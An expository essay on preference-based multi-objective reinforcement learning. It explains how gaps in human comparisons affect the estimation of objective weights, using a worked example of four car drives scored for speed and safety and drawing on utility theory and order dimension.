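# Incomplete preference orderings and the estimation of objective weights

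## Behaviours, objectives and rankings with gaps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. Writing one is hard, partly because the numbers are often arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study of medical treatment in which a patient's death earned a reward of −60, though there is no obvious reason to choose −60 over −600.

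Preference-based reinforcement learning does not use the hand-written numbers. A person picks the better of two behaviours, and the program infers a reward function from many such choices. A behaviour is any course of action that a person can watch and judge, such as one drive by a car. Researchers call it a trajectory, and a short clip of it a segment.

Most tasks have more than one thing to get right, though. A car should be fast, but it should also be safe, and each such respect in which people judge behaviours is an objective. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difficulty that follows. Users can compare two behaviours when they attend to a single objective. Ranking all the behaviours overall is often hard for them. And without the overall ranking, an algorithm struggles to work out how much each objective matters relative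 to the others. (Their own method avoids the estimation by stating the weights in the question and learning what to do under every weighting.)

How much damage the missing ranking does depends on why it is missing, and it helps to have some small numbers to look at.

### Four drives

Suppose a user watches four drives by the same car, each scored out of ten for speed and for safety. Drive A scores 9 for speed and 2 for safety. A behaviour's score vector is the list of its scores, so A's score vector is (9, 2). B has (6, 6), C has (2, 9) and D has (5, 4).

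The order is A, B, D, C on speed alone and C, B, D, A on safety alone. Both orderings are complete, meaning that for every pair, the user either prefers one or ranks them equal. A user who gives both orderings has in effect made twelve comparisons, six on each objective.

Combining the speed and safety orders ranks only one of the six pairs of drives. One behaviour dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is both faster and safer. The other five pairs are conflict pairs, in which one drive is faster and the other is safer, so dominance doesn't rank them. The result is a partial ordering, which is consistent but incomplete. No drive dominates A, B or C, and these three form the Pareto front. D is the only drive that the user can reject without deciding how much speed matters relative to safety.

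Dominance settles only one in six pairs in this example because speed and safety conflict so strongly. The share also falls as the number of objectives grows. If scores on different objectives were independent, dominance would settle half of all pairs with two objectives, a quarter with three, and a sixteenth with five.

To rank a conflict pair, the user needs something like an exchange rate between objectives. The usual form is a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. Linear scalarization multiplies each score in a score vector by its weight and adds the results to get a single number. Here are the drives under three weight vectors.

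| Drive | Speed | Safety | Overall, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Overall, 0.8 on speed | Overall, 0.8 on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With equal weights, B wins, A and C tie, and D comes last. If the weights favour one objective strongly enough, the overall order becomes the same as the order on that objective alone. Every column has a complete ordering, and Mu, Luan and Jia observe that any given weight vector induces one. A user with settled weights who could also do the sums would therefore have no gaps. If there is a gap, either the weights exist and the answer is missing, or the user has no settled weights. These two cases are very different for anyone estimating the weights.

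B also beats D in every column, and would do so under any other weights, so the one pair that dominance settles carries no information about the weights. The twelve single-objective answers carry none either, since A is faster than B whatever weight speed has. All the information is in the conflict pairs, where an answer rules out some weight vectors but not others, and those are exactly the pairs that people find hard.

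Weights of this kind are also a simplification. If a drive that scores (5, 5) replaced B, neither A nor C would dominate it, so it would be on the Pareto front, and a cautious person might well like it best. But its overall score would be 5 under any weights, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5.5, so no weight vector would rank the balanced drive first. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) still use linear scalarization in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, and note that it can recover the whole front when the front is convex, which roughly means that it doesn't dip inward as it does here between A and C.

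### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up the method that much later work follows. While the program acts on its current estimate of the reward, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network that predicts reward is trained to fit the answers so far, which gives the program a better estimate to act on. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and the tasks with real human feedback took them between half an hour and five hours in total.

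The link between reward and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write R(x) for the total reward of behaviour x. Then

P(x preferred to y) = exp(R(x)) / [exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y)))]

The probability that a person prefers one behaviour to another depends only on the difference in reward between them. It rises with that difference along an S-shaped curve from near zero to near one, and is one half when the rewards are equal. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference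 in reward is very large.

If R is a drive's overall score with equal weights, the model gives B an 82% chance of beating D and a 62% chance of beating A, while A and C have an even chance against each other. Mu, Luan and Jia use the same formula with a weighted sum in place of R, so the probabilities depend on the weights. Raising the weight on speed to 0.8 lowers B's chance against A from 62% to 17%. In their set-up, each question specifies the weights and the algorithm learns the scores. If the scores are known and the weights are not, the formula can instead be used to infer the weights. For example, a user who keeps choosing B over A probably doesn't put a weight of 0.8 on speed.

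But the formula allows only two outcomes, whose probabilities sum to one, so it cannot represent a person who considers A and C and picks neither.

### Why a pair may have no answer

The least interesting reason for a gap is that nobody asked the user to compare that pair. Four drives make six pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied a delivery van moving about a ten-by-ten grid. The distinct three-step segments form nearly 30 million pairs, and the final dataset has 1,812 answers covering 1,245 of them. A gap of this kind carries no information about the user. Logic can sometimes fill it, since a consistent user who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

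A second possibility is that the user could not see the difference, or did not understand what they were looking at. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that people struggle to choose between very similar segments. Their method looks for pairs that are easier to tell apart, and they report that this made labelling more efficient in experiments with human labellers. Misunderstanding is a separate problem and can be a large one. Of the 143 people whom Knox and colleagues recruited, 58 did too badly on a comprehension test for their data to be usable, and another 35 at some point preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, which left 50. The excluded participants did answer, so confusion can produce wrong answers as well as blanks.

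A user may also be indifferent, meaning they understood both drives, compared them and judged them equally good. Strictly speaking, this is an answer, and it becomes a blank only when the interface has no button for it or the data format cannot store it. The drives need not be similar for a user to be indifferent. A user with equal weights is exactly indifferent between A and C, the least similar pair in the set.

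Finally, the objectives may conflict and the user may refuse to trade them off. This user sees that A is quick and C is careful, but does not consider them equal and will not rank either one first. This is called incomparability. Fürnkranz and colleagues define it using a single relation, "at least as good as". If the relation holds in only one direction, the user has a strict preference. If it holds in both, the user is indifferent, and if it holds in neither, the two behaviours are incomparable. Their example is a program with several goals, where one behaviour is better on one goal and worse on another.

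Drago and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, separating real conflict between objectives from incomplete data, ambiguous requests and lapses of rationality. Their theory covers only conflict. They argue that a refusal caused by conflict is informative because it shows where the objectives clash. This seems right, provided one knows that conflict caused the refusal.

### What becomes of a blank

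An algorithm that receives only a blank cannot determine the reason for it. A missing verdict on A and C is recorded the same way whether nobody asked, the video was blurry, the user thought it a tie, or the user would not choose. The score vectors narrow the explanations for only one of the six pairs, B and D. Because B dominates D, a blank there cannot come from conflict, and a user who cares at all about speed or safety would not be indifferent, so either the question went unasked or the user missed something.

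Recording whether an evaluator judged two options equal or could not compare them would take little effort. Chess annotators have separate symbols for positions with equal chances and positions whose evaluation is unclear, as Fürnkranz and colleagues show. Reinforcement learning researchers have been less careful. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They recorded "equally good" as a label split evenly between the clips, but left comparisons marked "impossible to compare" out of the database. Knox and colleagues had buttons for "same" and "can't tell" and excluded the "can't tell" answers, though they mention that one might try to extract information from them. Mu, Luan and Jia use the label 0.5 for both equivalence and ambiguous judgement.

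*CLARIFY* skips the blanks when it fits the reward, but it also builds an internal map of behaviours, where it uses the blanks to pull two segments closer together when a person could not choose between them. This is sensible if the segments were nearly identical. But if the person refused to choose between A and C because of the conflict, the same step pulls together the two drives that are furthest apart.

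Each of these conventions assumes a reason why the answer is missing, and that assumption can greatly affect the estimated weights. Suppose a user says that B is better than D and refuses to compare any of the five conflict pairs. If the algorithm drops the refusals, the only remaining answer is true under every weight vector, so the algorithm learns nothing about the weights. This does no harm, but dropping the answer of a user who really was indifferent between A and C would lose very useful information, since with these scores A and C tie only when speed and safety count equally.

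Suppose that the algorithm is given the scores and records each refusal to choose among A, B and C as a tie. These three ties cannot all be real, because A and C score equally only at equal weights, where B scores higher than both. The Bradley-Terry model will fit them anyway. The tie between A and B and the tie between B and C pull the estimate equally in opposite directions, so it comes out at exactly 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety. This estimate treats a unit of speed as worth one unit of safety, although the user declined to say how much it was worth.

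## Preference theory without a complete ordering

Long before anyone trained a program on human comparisons, economists worked out in some detail what a person's preferences look like when the person has no settled rate for trading one objective against another.

### The completeness axiom and its critics

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which requires that for every pair of options, a person finds at least one at least as good as the other. Three more axioms normally accompany it. Transitivity requires that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Independence requires that two options keep their order when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third option. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome be so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it always determines the choice. A person who satisfies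 all four axioms behaves as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded this theory in the 1940s, used gambles to get the numbers. Suppose a user with equal weights ranks B first at 6.0 and D last at 4.5, with C in between at 5.5, and must choose between C for certain and a gamble that gives B with some probability and D otherwise. The user takes C if B is unlikely and the gamble if B is nearly certain. At a probability of exactly two thirds the user is indifferent, so C's utility lies two thirds of the way from D's to B's. The procedure requires the user to have an answer at every probability, which completeness guarantees.

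Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about the completeness axiom. They conceded that a person may be unable to rank two options or to call them equally desirable, and that a theory that allows for this might be more realistic. They thought that whether people can always compare two options was a question of fact, and experimenters have since tried to settle it by letting people decline to choose. They also saw that a theory without the axiom could give each option a list of numbers instead of a single one, but they found it more complicated and less satisfactory and didn't pursue it. Drago and colleagues cite these doubts in support of letting users answer "incomparable".

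Hill (2018) notes that later critics have objected both that the completeness axiom is psychologically unrealistic and that rationality doesn't require it. Robert Aumann made both objections. He thought that people violate the other axioms too, but that those are at least good advice, whereas it is hard to see why a rational person must have a view on every pair of options. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume completeness. In this theory, if a person prefers x to y, then x has the higher utility, but x can have the higher utility without the person preferring it. Many different utility functions can therefore represent the same person's preferences.

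### Several utility functions in place of one

A one-way function loses information, because nobody can tell from the numbers which rankings the person holds and which come from the choice of function. The remedy is to use several functions at once. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, represents preferences with a vector of utilities, where

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility function u in the set.

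One option is preferred to another if its value is at least as high under every utility function in the set and higher under at least one. If all the functions give the two options equal values, the person is indifferent between them. If some functions give x a higher value and others give y a higher value, x and y are incomparable. The full set of functions reproduces the original ordering exactly, including its incomparable pairs.

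Ok proved his results for preferences that are, in a technical sense, not too incomplete. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) found that the requirements for representing preferences with a set of utility functions are surprisingly weak, unless the set must be finite.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove the version for gambles in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. They drop completeness, keep the other standard axioms, and show that a person prefers one gamble to another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in some set. The result holds when the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of drives meets. They also show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, which matters to anyone who wants to estimate it.

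With linear scalarization, each utility function is a weighted sum of scores, so a set of functions becomes a set W of weight vectors:

x is at least as good as y if and only if w·x ≥ w·y for every weight vector w in W,

where w·x is the overall score of x under the weights w. If W contains a single weight vector, the ordering is complete. If W contains every possible weight vector, only dominance is left. Most of the interesting users are somewhere in between.

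### A user with speed weights from 0.45 to 0.60

Suppose a user's speed weights cover every value from 0.45 to 0.60, with the remainder on safety. A drive's overall score is linear in the speed weight, so a drive that scores higher than another at both ends of the interval also scores higher everywhere between them. A table comparing drives therefore needs only two columns of scores, one for each end of the interval.

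| Drive | Speed | Safety | Overall, 0.45 on speed | Overall, 0.60 on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.15 | 6.20 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.85 | 4.80 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.45 | 4.60 |

B beats C in both columns, and A, B and C all beat D. But A moves from third at one end of the interval to first at the other, overtaking C at a weight of 0.50 and B at about 0.57, so the user does not rank A against either of them. This range of weights settles four of the six pairs, whereas dominance settled one.

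Such a user has no single true weight vector for an algorithm to estimate. An estimated speed weight of 0.52 implies that B is better than A and A is better than C, but the user holds neither view. An estimate of 0.58 implies that A is better than B. Both estimates fit all four of the user's rankings, so more answers of the same kind will not rule out either one. Each gives a valid utility function in Aumann's one-way sense, but the algorithm adds the extra rankings.

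It is better to estimate the interval itself, and the gamble between B and D shows how. The user with equal weights was indifferent between C and the gamble when the chance of B was two thirds. The user with the range of weights prefers C when the chance of B is below 14%, prefers the gamble when it is above 90%, and ranks neither above the other in between. The 14% corresponds to a speed weight of 0.60 and the 90% to 0.45, so these thresholds give the ends of the interval. This illustrates the uniqueness result, which fixes only the ends because a user with just the two weights 0.45 and 0.60 would have exactly the same preferences.

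The six plain comparisons are much less precise. The user would give the same answers with any interval that starts between 0.43 and 0.50 and ends between 0.57 and 0.625.

### Telling a gap from a tie

All this assumes that the user's silence about A and C isn't just indifference. Philosophers test for indifference with the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used the pattern behind it as the mark of what he called incommensurable options, and Ruth Chang has done much to develop the argument.

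The test is to improve one of the two options slightly and ask the user to compare them again. Suppose C+ is C with its safety score raised from 9 to 9.5. For a user with equal weights, A and C tie at 5.5 and C+ scores 5.75, which breaks the tie, as any improvement would, however small. The user with the range of weights also prefers C+ to C, but still can't rank A against C+, because A scores higher at one end of the range and C+ at the other. Even raising C's safety score to 10 wouldn't change this. So if a user won't rank A against C, prefers C+ to C, and still won't rank A against C+, the user was not indifferent between A and C.

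The drives are an example. B is better than C, and the user doesn't rank A against either of them. If A were exactly as good as C, B would have to be better than A, but the user doesn't rank those two.

The reasoning assumes that indifference is transitive, which may not be true of real users. Consider someone who weights speed and safety equally but can't detect an overall difference of less than half a point when one option is faster and the other is safer. This person sees that C+ beats C, because the two differ only in safety, but doesn't notice that C+ beats A by a quarter of a point. The user with a range of weights gives the same answers. Larger improvements can help distinguish the two users. If the safety score rises to a perfect ten, the lead over A is half a point and this person notices it, while the user with the range of weights still has no ranking.

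Gustafsson and Espinoza objected that the small-improvement argument's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replied that changing one premise removes the conflict. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derived the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. The test is therefore good evidence about users who meet those conditions.

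Even a user who passes the test may not have incomplete preferences. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which would make them comparable after all. John Broome thinks such comparisons are vague. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses the choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law, where it seems reasonable not to judge either career at least as preferred as the other. The two standard interpretations are that rational preferences may be incomplete and that they may be indeterminate. If they are indeterminate, there is no definite fact about which career the person prefers, much as there is none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this second interpretation, each speed weight between 0.45 and 0.60 is an acceptable way of making a vague concern for safety precise.

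A more ordinary possibility is that the user has an exact weight but doesn't know what it is. Incompleteness, vagueness and ignorance all produce refusals on the same pairs, so the refusals alone are not enough to distinguish them. A user who doesn't know the weight might discover it by thinking longer or by riding in the car. If the user's preferences are incomplete or vague, there is no exact weight to discover, and a more precise estimate than the interval would be a mistake.

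### Evidence from choices

So far the user has been able to say "I can't rank these". Economists often prefer evidence from people's choices, which makes it harder to tell indifference from an inability to rank. A user who picks A over C on Monday and C over A on Tuesday could be indifferent or undecided.

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 that choices from larger sets can distinguish indecision from indifference. Suppose one can observe every option that a person finds acceptable in a given set. Offered A and C, the user with the range of weights would accept either. Offered A, B and C, the user would accept A or B but not C, because B is better than C. A person who is indifferent between two options treats them as interchangeable in every set, so if the user were indifferent between A and C, adding B would have ruled out both or neither. It rules out only C, so the user must have been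 undecided.

This inference assumes that one can observe all the acceptable options, but a person who takes a drive takes only one. Repeated choices are the natural substitute. In 2022, Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid studied choices that vary at random, treating indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation as separate reasons for the variation. In the example, a person choosing repeatedly between A and C would sometimes choose each, but the same person choosing repeatedly among A, B and C would choose A and B and never C. This method takes many questions, and a single mistaken choice of C could spoil the inference. Asking users directly takes fewer questions. Drago and colleagues build a statistical model with an "incomparable" label, and they take the four possible answers (a preference for either option, indifference or incomparability) from Eliaz and Ok.

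### Money pumps

The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose a person to a sure loss. Suppose the user has B and somebody offers A in exchange. The user doesn't rank the two, so may accept. The user doesn't rank A and C either, so may then trade A for C. But the user prefers B to C and would pay a small fee to get B back. The user would then have B again but less money, and the cycle could repeat.

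In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality. He claims that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence.

An obvious reply is that the user didn't have to accept the swaps. In the classic money pump, a person prefers A to B, C to A and B to C, so they want every swap. Here the first two swaps are merely permissible, and a user who turned down either would lose nothing. Gustafsson's stronger version tries to block this reply by adding a principle of precaution, roughly that one should stay out of a situation in which one could permissibly end up worse off and could not end up better off. Critics find the principle hard to accept, because a person can enter the situation and not take the bad option.

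Another reply is that the user can follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up B for A, the user refuses C, which stops the pump. The rule makes choices depend on the past, so two people with identical preferences who both hold A and are offered C may rightly act differently, which is odd but hardly seems irrational.

Another objection is that a user who follows the rule looks like someone with complete preferences. The user who accepted A for B and refused C for A made the same choices as a person with a speed weight of 0.58 would. An algorithm given only these choices could reasonably estimate a weight above 0.57. If the same user had refused the first swap, the estimate would have been below 0.57, even though the user's preferences would have been the same. The difference between the estimates reflects an arbitrary choice that the user made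 once.

The money pump argument seems to establish less than its defenders want. A person with gaps in their preferences needs some policy for dealing with a series of offers, such as the rule above or a plan made in advance. Keeping to a fixed exchange rate is one such policy, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only rational one.

### Choosing without a best option

A program that drives a car has to choose an option even if its user does not rank A and B against each other. Amartya Sen (1997) distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a maximal option, which is one that no other available option is better than. If a person's preferences are complete and the menu is finite, the best and maximal options are the same, but if the preferences are incomplete, there can be maximal options and no best one.

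Sen uses the example of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the haystacks are incomparable, neither is best, but both are maximal. Either is better than starving, so the ass should eat one.

For the user with the range of weights, no drive is best, and A and B are maximal. C is on the Pareto front, but B beats it under every weight from 0.45 to 0.60, so the program can drop C without settling on a single weight. The example also bears on the small-improvement argument. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the argument need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveals one only if the underlying relation is complete. In the example, a user whose preferences have gaps can still choose a drive that no other drive beats.

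*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) applies the same idea to policies, the rules by which a program chooses its actions. Once each behaviour has a vector of utilities, each policy has a vector of expected utilities, and a policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it.

### How many rankings a partial ordering needs

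The examples so far started from known objectives. An algorithm might instead start with only a user's rankings and the gaps in them, and try to infer how many objectives underlie both.

The order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941, is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to define a partial ordering in which x is above y exactly when x is above y in every ranking. For the user with the range of weights, the rankings at the two ends of the interval are B, C, A, D and A, B, C, D. Both put B above C and D last, but they differ on whether A is above B and C. The dimension is two because a single complete ranking would order A relative to B and C, which the partial ordering does not.

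Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove that this number is also the fewest utility functions needed to represent the preferences. According to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), the same holds for any countable set of options. Candeal's *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* characterizes the partial orderings that a finite set of utility functions can represent. The two numbers can differ if the options form a continuum. For example, a user who ranks drives by safety, and uses speed only to break exact ties, has a complete ranking and hence a dimension of one. But if scores can take any value on a continuous scale, neither a single utility function nor any countable set of them can represent that ranking.

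Two complete rankings are not always enough to represent a partial ordering. For example, six drives might each be scored good or bad on speed, safety and comfort. Three are each good on a different single objective, and the other three are each bad on a different single objective. The drive that is bad only on speed dominates the drives that are good only on safety or only on comfort, but not the one that is good only on speed. Representing this partial ordering takes three complete rankings, and no partial ordering of fewer than six items needs that many.

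Finding the order dimension is hard in general. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether a partial ordering has dimension at most three is NP-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves the problem in a time that stays manageable as the number of items grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Drago, Mussi and Metelli point out that constructing the smallest set of utility functions is therefore NP-hard too. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor appreciably smaller than the number of behaviours.

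The method that Drago, Mussi and Metelli propose quickly finds a set of rankings that works but may be larger than necessary. It begins by dividing the behaviours into chains, which are groups in which the user ranks every pair. The smallest possible number of chains equals the size of the largest group in which the user ranks no pair. Each chain then yields one complete ranking. A standard way to get it is to place the chain's members above everything that the user doesn't rank against them. In the example, B, C and D form one chain and A forms the other. Placing B and C above A gives B, C, A, D, and placing A above B and C gives A, B, C, D. These happen to be the rankings at speed weights of 0.45 and 0.60.

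The difficulty matters less if the objectives are known in advance, and in their later paper Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows how many there are. The order dimension can then be used to check the model. With only speed and safety and a linear scalarization, the rankings at the two ends of the interval always determine a user's preferences, so the dimension can't exceed two. Testing for a dimension of two is fast, unlike testing for three. If a user's answers about the drives require a third ranking, either some answers are mistakes or the user cares about something the two scores leave out.

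## What comparisons reveal about weights

If an algorithm knows how every drive scores on speed and on safety but not the user's weights, it can work out exactly which weights are consistent with the user's answer about which drive is better overall.

### How one answer cuts the space of weights

Let x and y be the score vectors of two behaviours and w the user's weight vector. Under linear scalarization, a user who prefers x to y must give x the higher overall score:

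w·x > w·y, or equivalently w·(x − y) > 0.

Since the algorithm knows the two behaviours' scores, x and y, the answer constrains only the weights. The behaviours tie when the weight vector w satisfies w·(x − y) = 0. The weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a line through the origin with two objectives, a plane with three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent with more. The answer keeps the weights in the half-space on one side of this boundary and excludes those in the half-space on the other. The weights consistent with every answer make up the feasible weight set.

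Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters, because doubling every weight doesn't change the answer to any comparison. With n objectives, there are therefore n − 1 unknown numbers. For speed and safety there is only one, so we can write the weight on speed as w and the weight on safety as 1 − w.

In a conflict pair, x − y has both positive and negative entries, so some positive weight vectors lie on each side of the plane, and the cut removes those on one side. If x dominates y, no entry is negative and at least one is positive, so w·(x − y) is positive for every vector of positive weights and the cut removes nothing. Comparisons on a single objective don't involve w, so they remove nothing either.

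### Six pairs and their thresholds

A scores 3 points higher than B on speed and 4 points lower on safety. A has the higher weighted score if 3w − 4(1 − w) > 0, which means w > 4/7. The same calculation gives a threshold for every conflict pair.

| Pair | Difference in speed | Difference in safety | Speed weights at which the first drive wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | −4 | above 4/7 (0.571) |
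| B and C | 4 | −3 | above 3/7 (0.429) |
| A and C | 7 | −7 | above 1/2 |
| A and D | 4 | −2 | above 1/3 |
| C and D | −3 | 5 | below 5/8 (0.625) |
| B and D | 1 | 2 | all |

The twelve answers that fully rank the options on speed and on safety allow any w from 0 to 1. One answer about whether A or C is better overall halves that range.

The user whose speed weights run from 0.45 to 0.60 leaves A–B and A–C unanswered, so the algorithm receives four answers. The preference for B over C puts w above 3/7, and the preference for C over D puts it below 5/8. Together they confine w to about a fifth of its original range. The other two answers don't narrow it further, since the preference for A over D requires only that w exceed 1/3, and the preference for B over D follows from the first two.

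This sort of redundancy is common. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use half-spaces to build a short "driver's test" that checks whether a robot's values match a person's. In a driving simulation they put up to 100 comparisons to a simulated human, then removed the close calls and the answers that other answers already implied. One test with perfect accuracy needed only six of 100 questions. Beyond about 50 questions, further answers hardly improved accuracy. (A pilot with real people's answers reached 72%, so the simulated results are probably optimistic.)

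How much the remaining range of w matters depends on how the algorithm will use the weights. C is the best drive when w is below 3/7, B is best between 3/7 and 4/7, and A is best above 4/7. The four answers have ruled out C, but either A or B could still be best. Asking the user to compare A and B would show which one is. Asking about A and C would do so only if the user preferred C, because w would then be between 3/7 and 1/2, where B is best.

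Within each of those three regions, the exact weight doesn't affect the choice. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) reports the same pattern for a planner choosing paths. Across 3,000 random weight vectors, the error in the weights was spread evenly, but the error in the resulting paths took only a few values because many weight vectors led to the same path. An algorithm can therefore choose well despite a large error in its weights, but even a small error can lead to a bad choice if the true weights lie just across a threshold.

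An estimate can also be accurate while the weights remain very uncertain. Another user might have a speed weight of exactly 0.75 and have answered only that A beats C. The feasible weights run from 0.5 to 1, and their average is 0.75, which is exactly right. But the algorithm can't confirm this from one answer, and it can't yet rule out weights at which B is best. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason for measuring how well all of a learner's candidate weights agree with the true weights on average, instead of checking only the direction of their mean.

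Hard cuts also give the algorithm no way to recover from a mistaken answer. If the user with the range of weights meant to pick C over D but clicked on D, the algorithm would conclude that w is above 5/8. This is consistent with the other three answers, so the error would go undetected, but it would exclude every weight the user holds and make A the certain winner. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds methods of this type highly vulnerable to false answers unless their designers build in some protection. The Bradley-Terry model is one form of protection, since it makes weights on the wrong side of a cut less probable without ruling them out. Dominance pairs are also fairly good for detecting inattentive users, because a mistaken click on D over B would leave no feasible weights.

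### Users skip the pairs that would help most

The user with weights from 0.45 to 0.60 answers a pair if its threshold lies outside that range and declines if it lies inside. The user therefore answers the pairs with thresholds at 1/3, 3/7 and 5/8, and declines those at 1/2 and 4/7, which are the only two that would narrow the feasible interval further.

So the blanks are not a random sample of the questions. Users answer the easy pairs, which reveal little or nothing about the weights, and skip the conflict pairs that would reveal most. Even showing this user thousands of drives would only narrow the interval to 0.45–0.60, because the user would leave blank every pair that could narrow it further. If the user does have an exact weight, the answers can't locate it within that interval.

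A user with an exact weight can leave the same pairs unranked. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each user has fixed weights but picks an option only if its overall value exceeds the other's by more than some small margin. Otherwise the user replies "indistinguishable". With a speed weight of 0.52, the drives score 5.64, 6.00, 5.36 and 4.52. A and B differ by 0.36, A and C by 0.28, and every other pair by at least 0.64. If the margin is half a point, this user replies "indistinguishable" to A–B and A–C and gives the same four answers to the other pairs as the user with the range.

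An algorithm that drops the blanks ends up with a range for w of 3/7 to 5/8 for both people. If it were also given the fact that the user skips only close calls, it could narrow that range, even without the exact margin, because every skipped gap must be smaller than every answered gap. The A–B gap is smaller than the B–C gap only if w is above 1/2, and the A–C gap is smaller than the C–D gap only if w is below 6/11, or about 0.545. The remaining range is less than a quarter as wide, and B is the best drive throughout it.

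If the same two blanks are interpreted as incompleteness, the user's range of weights includes both 1/2 and 4/7, so no drive is best. Whether there is a best drive therefore depends on the algorithm's assumption about why the user left the blanks.

Shao and colleagues accept that nobody can recover exact weights from such a user, and aim for a nearly optimal policy instead. They also show that an algorithm can get the weights badly wrong if it treats "indistinguishable" as "equal". In their example, every policy after the first matches it on one objective and adds an improvement on another that is too small for the user to detect. If the algorithm treats the policies as exactly equal in value, the improvements must be worth nothing, so it puts all the weight on the first objective, whatever the user's real weights are.

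Both models describe when a person might decline to answer, but neither is evidence that people do skip questions this way. People might also skip hard pairs out of boredom, or answer them carelessly to finish sooner. But under either model, even a low rate of missing answers can remove most of the information needed to estimate the weights. This happens if a user answers 95% of the questions and the missing 5% are all near the user's own exchange rate.

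### Weights depend on the units

Suppose the car's designers start scoring safety out of 100 instead of 10. Every safety score is now ten times as large, though the drives and the user haven't changed. A user who gave speed and safety equal weights must now give safety a tenth of speed's weight, or safety would count for ten times as much as before. Since the weights must sum to one, they become 10/11 for speed and 1/11 for safety.

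Weights have meaning only together with the units of the scores, because together they give the rate at which the user would exchange safety for speed. To this user, one point of speed is worth one old point of safety or ten new points. Reading the new weights as a measure of importance would wrongly suggest that the user barely cares about safety. The question "Is safety more important than speed?" has no answer until somebody specifies how much of each.

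The change of units also affects how precise an estimate looks. The feasible interval from 3/7 to 5/8 becomes 0.88 to 0.94, which is less than a third as wide, though it allows exactly the same preferences. The midpoint also depends on the units, since the midpoint of the new interval corresponds to an old weight of 0.51, while the midpoint of the old one was 0.53. So does the result of an algorithm that begins by treating all weights as equally likely, because weights that are evenly spread in one set of units bunch together in another. A reported weight, or the error in it, is therefore hard to interpret unless the author also reports how the scores were measured.

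Adding a constant to every safety score, such as three points, changes neither the differences between drives nor any of the thresholds.

### Rewards learned separately have arbitrary scales

So far we have assumed that the algorithm is given the scores. Often it isn't, and a natural approach is to learn them from questions that people find easy. One reward model is trained on comparisons of speed and another on comparisons of safety, and the program adds their outputs.

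*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a system with roughly this structure. Several teachers, who may be experts in different things, each compare pairs of segments. In the motivating example, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot grasped an object, but it takes an expert to judge how stable the grasp is. The system fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each teacher's answers, with no shared parameters, and combines the rewards in a weighted sum. It trains a collection of policies under different weightings and lets each stakeholder pick a policy, rather than learning the weights from feedback.

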